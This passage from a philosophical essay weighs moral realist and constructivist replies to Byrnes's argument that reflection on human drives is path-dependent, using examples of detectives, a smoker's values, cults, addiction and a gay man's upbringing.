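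Byrnes says that if there is a true morality that doesn't depend on human drives, it would be a happy coincidence for reflection to arrive at it. A moral realist, who believes such a morality exists, can answer that it need not be a coincidence. De Font-Reaulx's suggestion about evolution provides a possible link between human drives and what is actually good, since creatures that found injury bad and companionship good were often right about what was good for them. The link is weakest for the values that matter most in moral arguments, because it is harder to see why evolution would make people right about how to treat strangers or pigs than why it would make them care about their own children.

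The realist has a stronger reply about path dependence. Two detectives who find the same clues in a different order may suspect different people, but there is still a fact about who committed the murder. Likewise, if people disagreed after long reflection, that would be evidence that they are bad at finding moral truths or that there are none, and Byrnes's argument doesn't show which. The realist may also say that nobody cares about belt loops because nothing about them matters, whereas a child's suffering moves people because they notice something bad. But this only redescribes Byrnes's account unless the realist can check what people seem to notice without relying on further feelings of the same kind.

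Someone else might hold that reflection determines what a person values, rather than discovering it. Path dependence threatens this view more directly, because the man deciding about his income would seem to have two incompatible sets of values. The best reply is to count as a person's values only those she would hold on every reasonable path of reflection. Perhaps the smoker would still love her daughter however she reflected, and would nearly always want to be rid of the craving, but would reach a different answer each time about how much to give to strangers. Then she has definite values about the first two and none yet about the third. She can be wrong about her values and can improve them by reflecting, at least until the paths divide.

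The view still has to say which paths of reflection are reasonable. Ten years of reflection inside a cult shouldn't count, and neither should reflection after heroin has changed what a person finds good. One of Wentworth and Lorell's readers suggested that people learn early in life to recognise some changes as legitimate, such as acquiring sexual desire at puberty, and others as illegitimate, such as becoming addicted. But the gay man who grew up among people who despised homosexuality had learned from them that his love was an illegitimate change. To say that he was wrong, a defender of reflection has to judge those early lessons, and cannot simply use them to decide which changes are legitimate.
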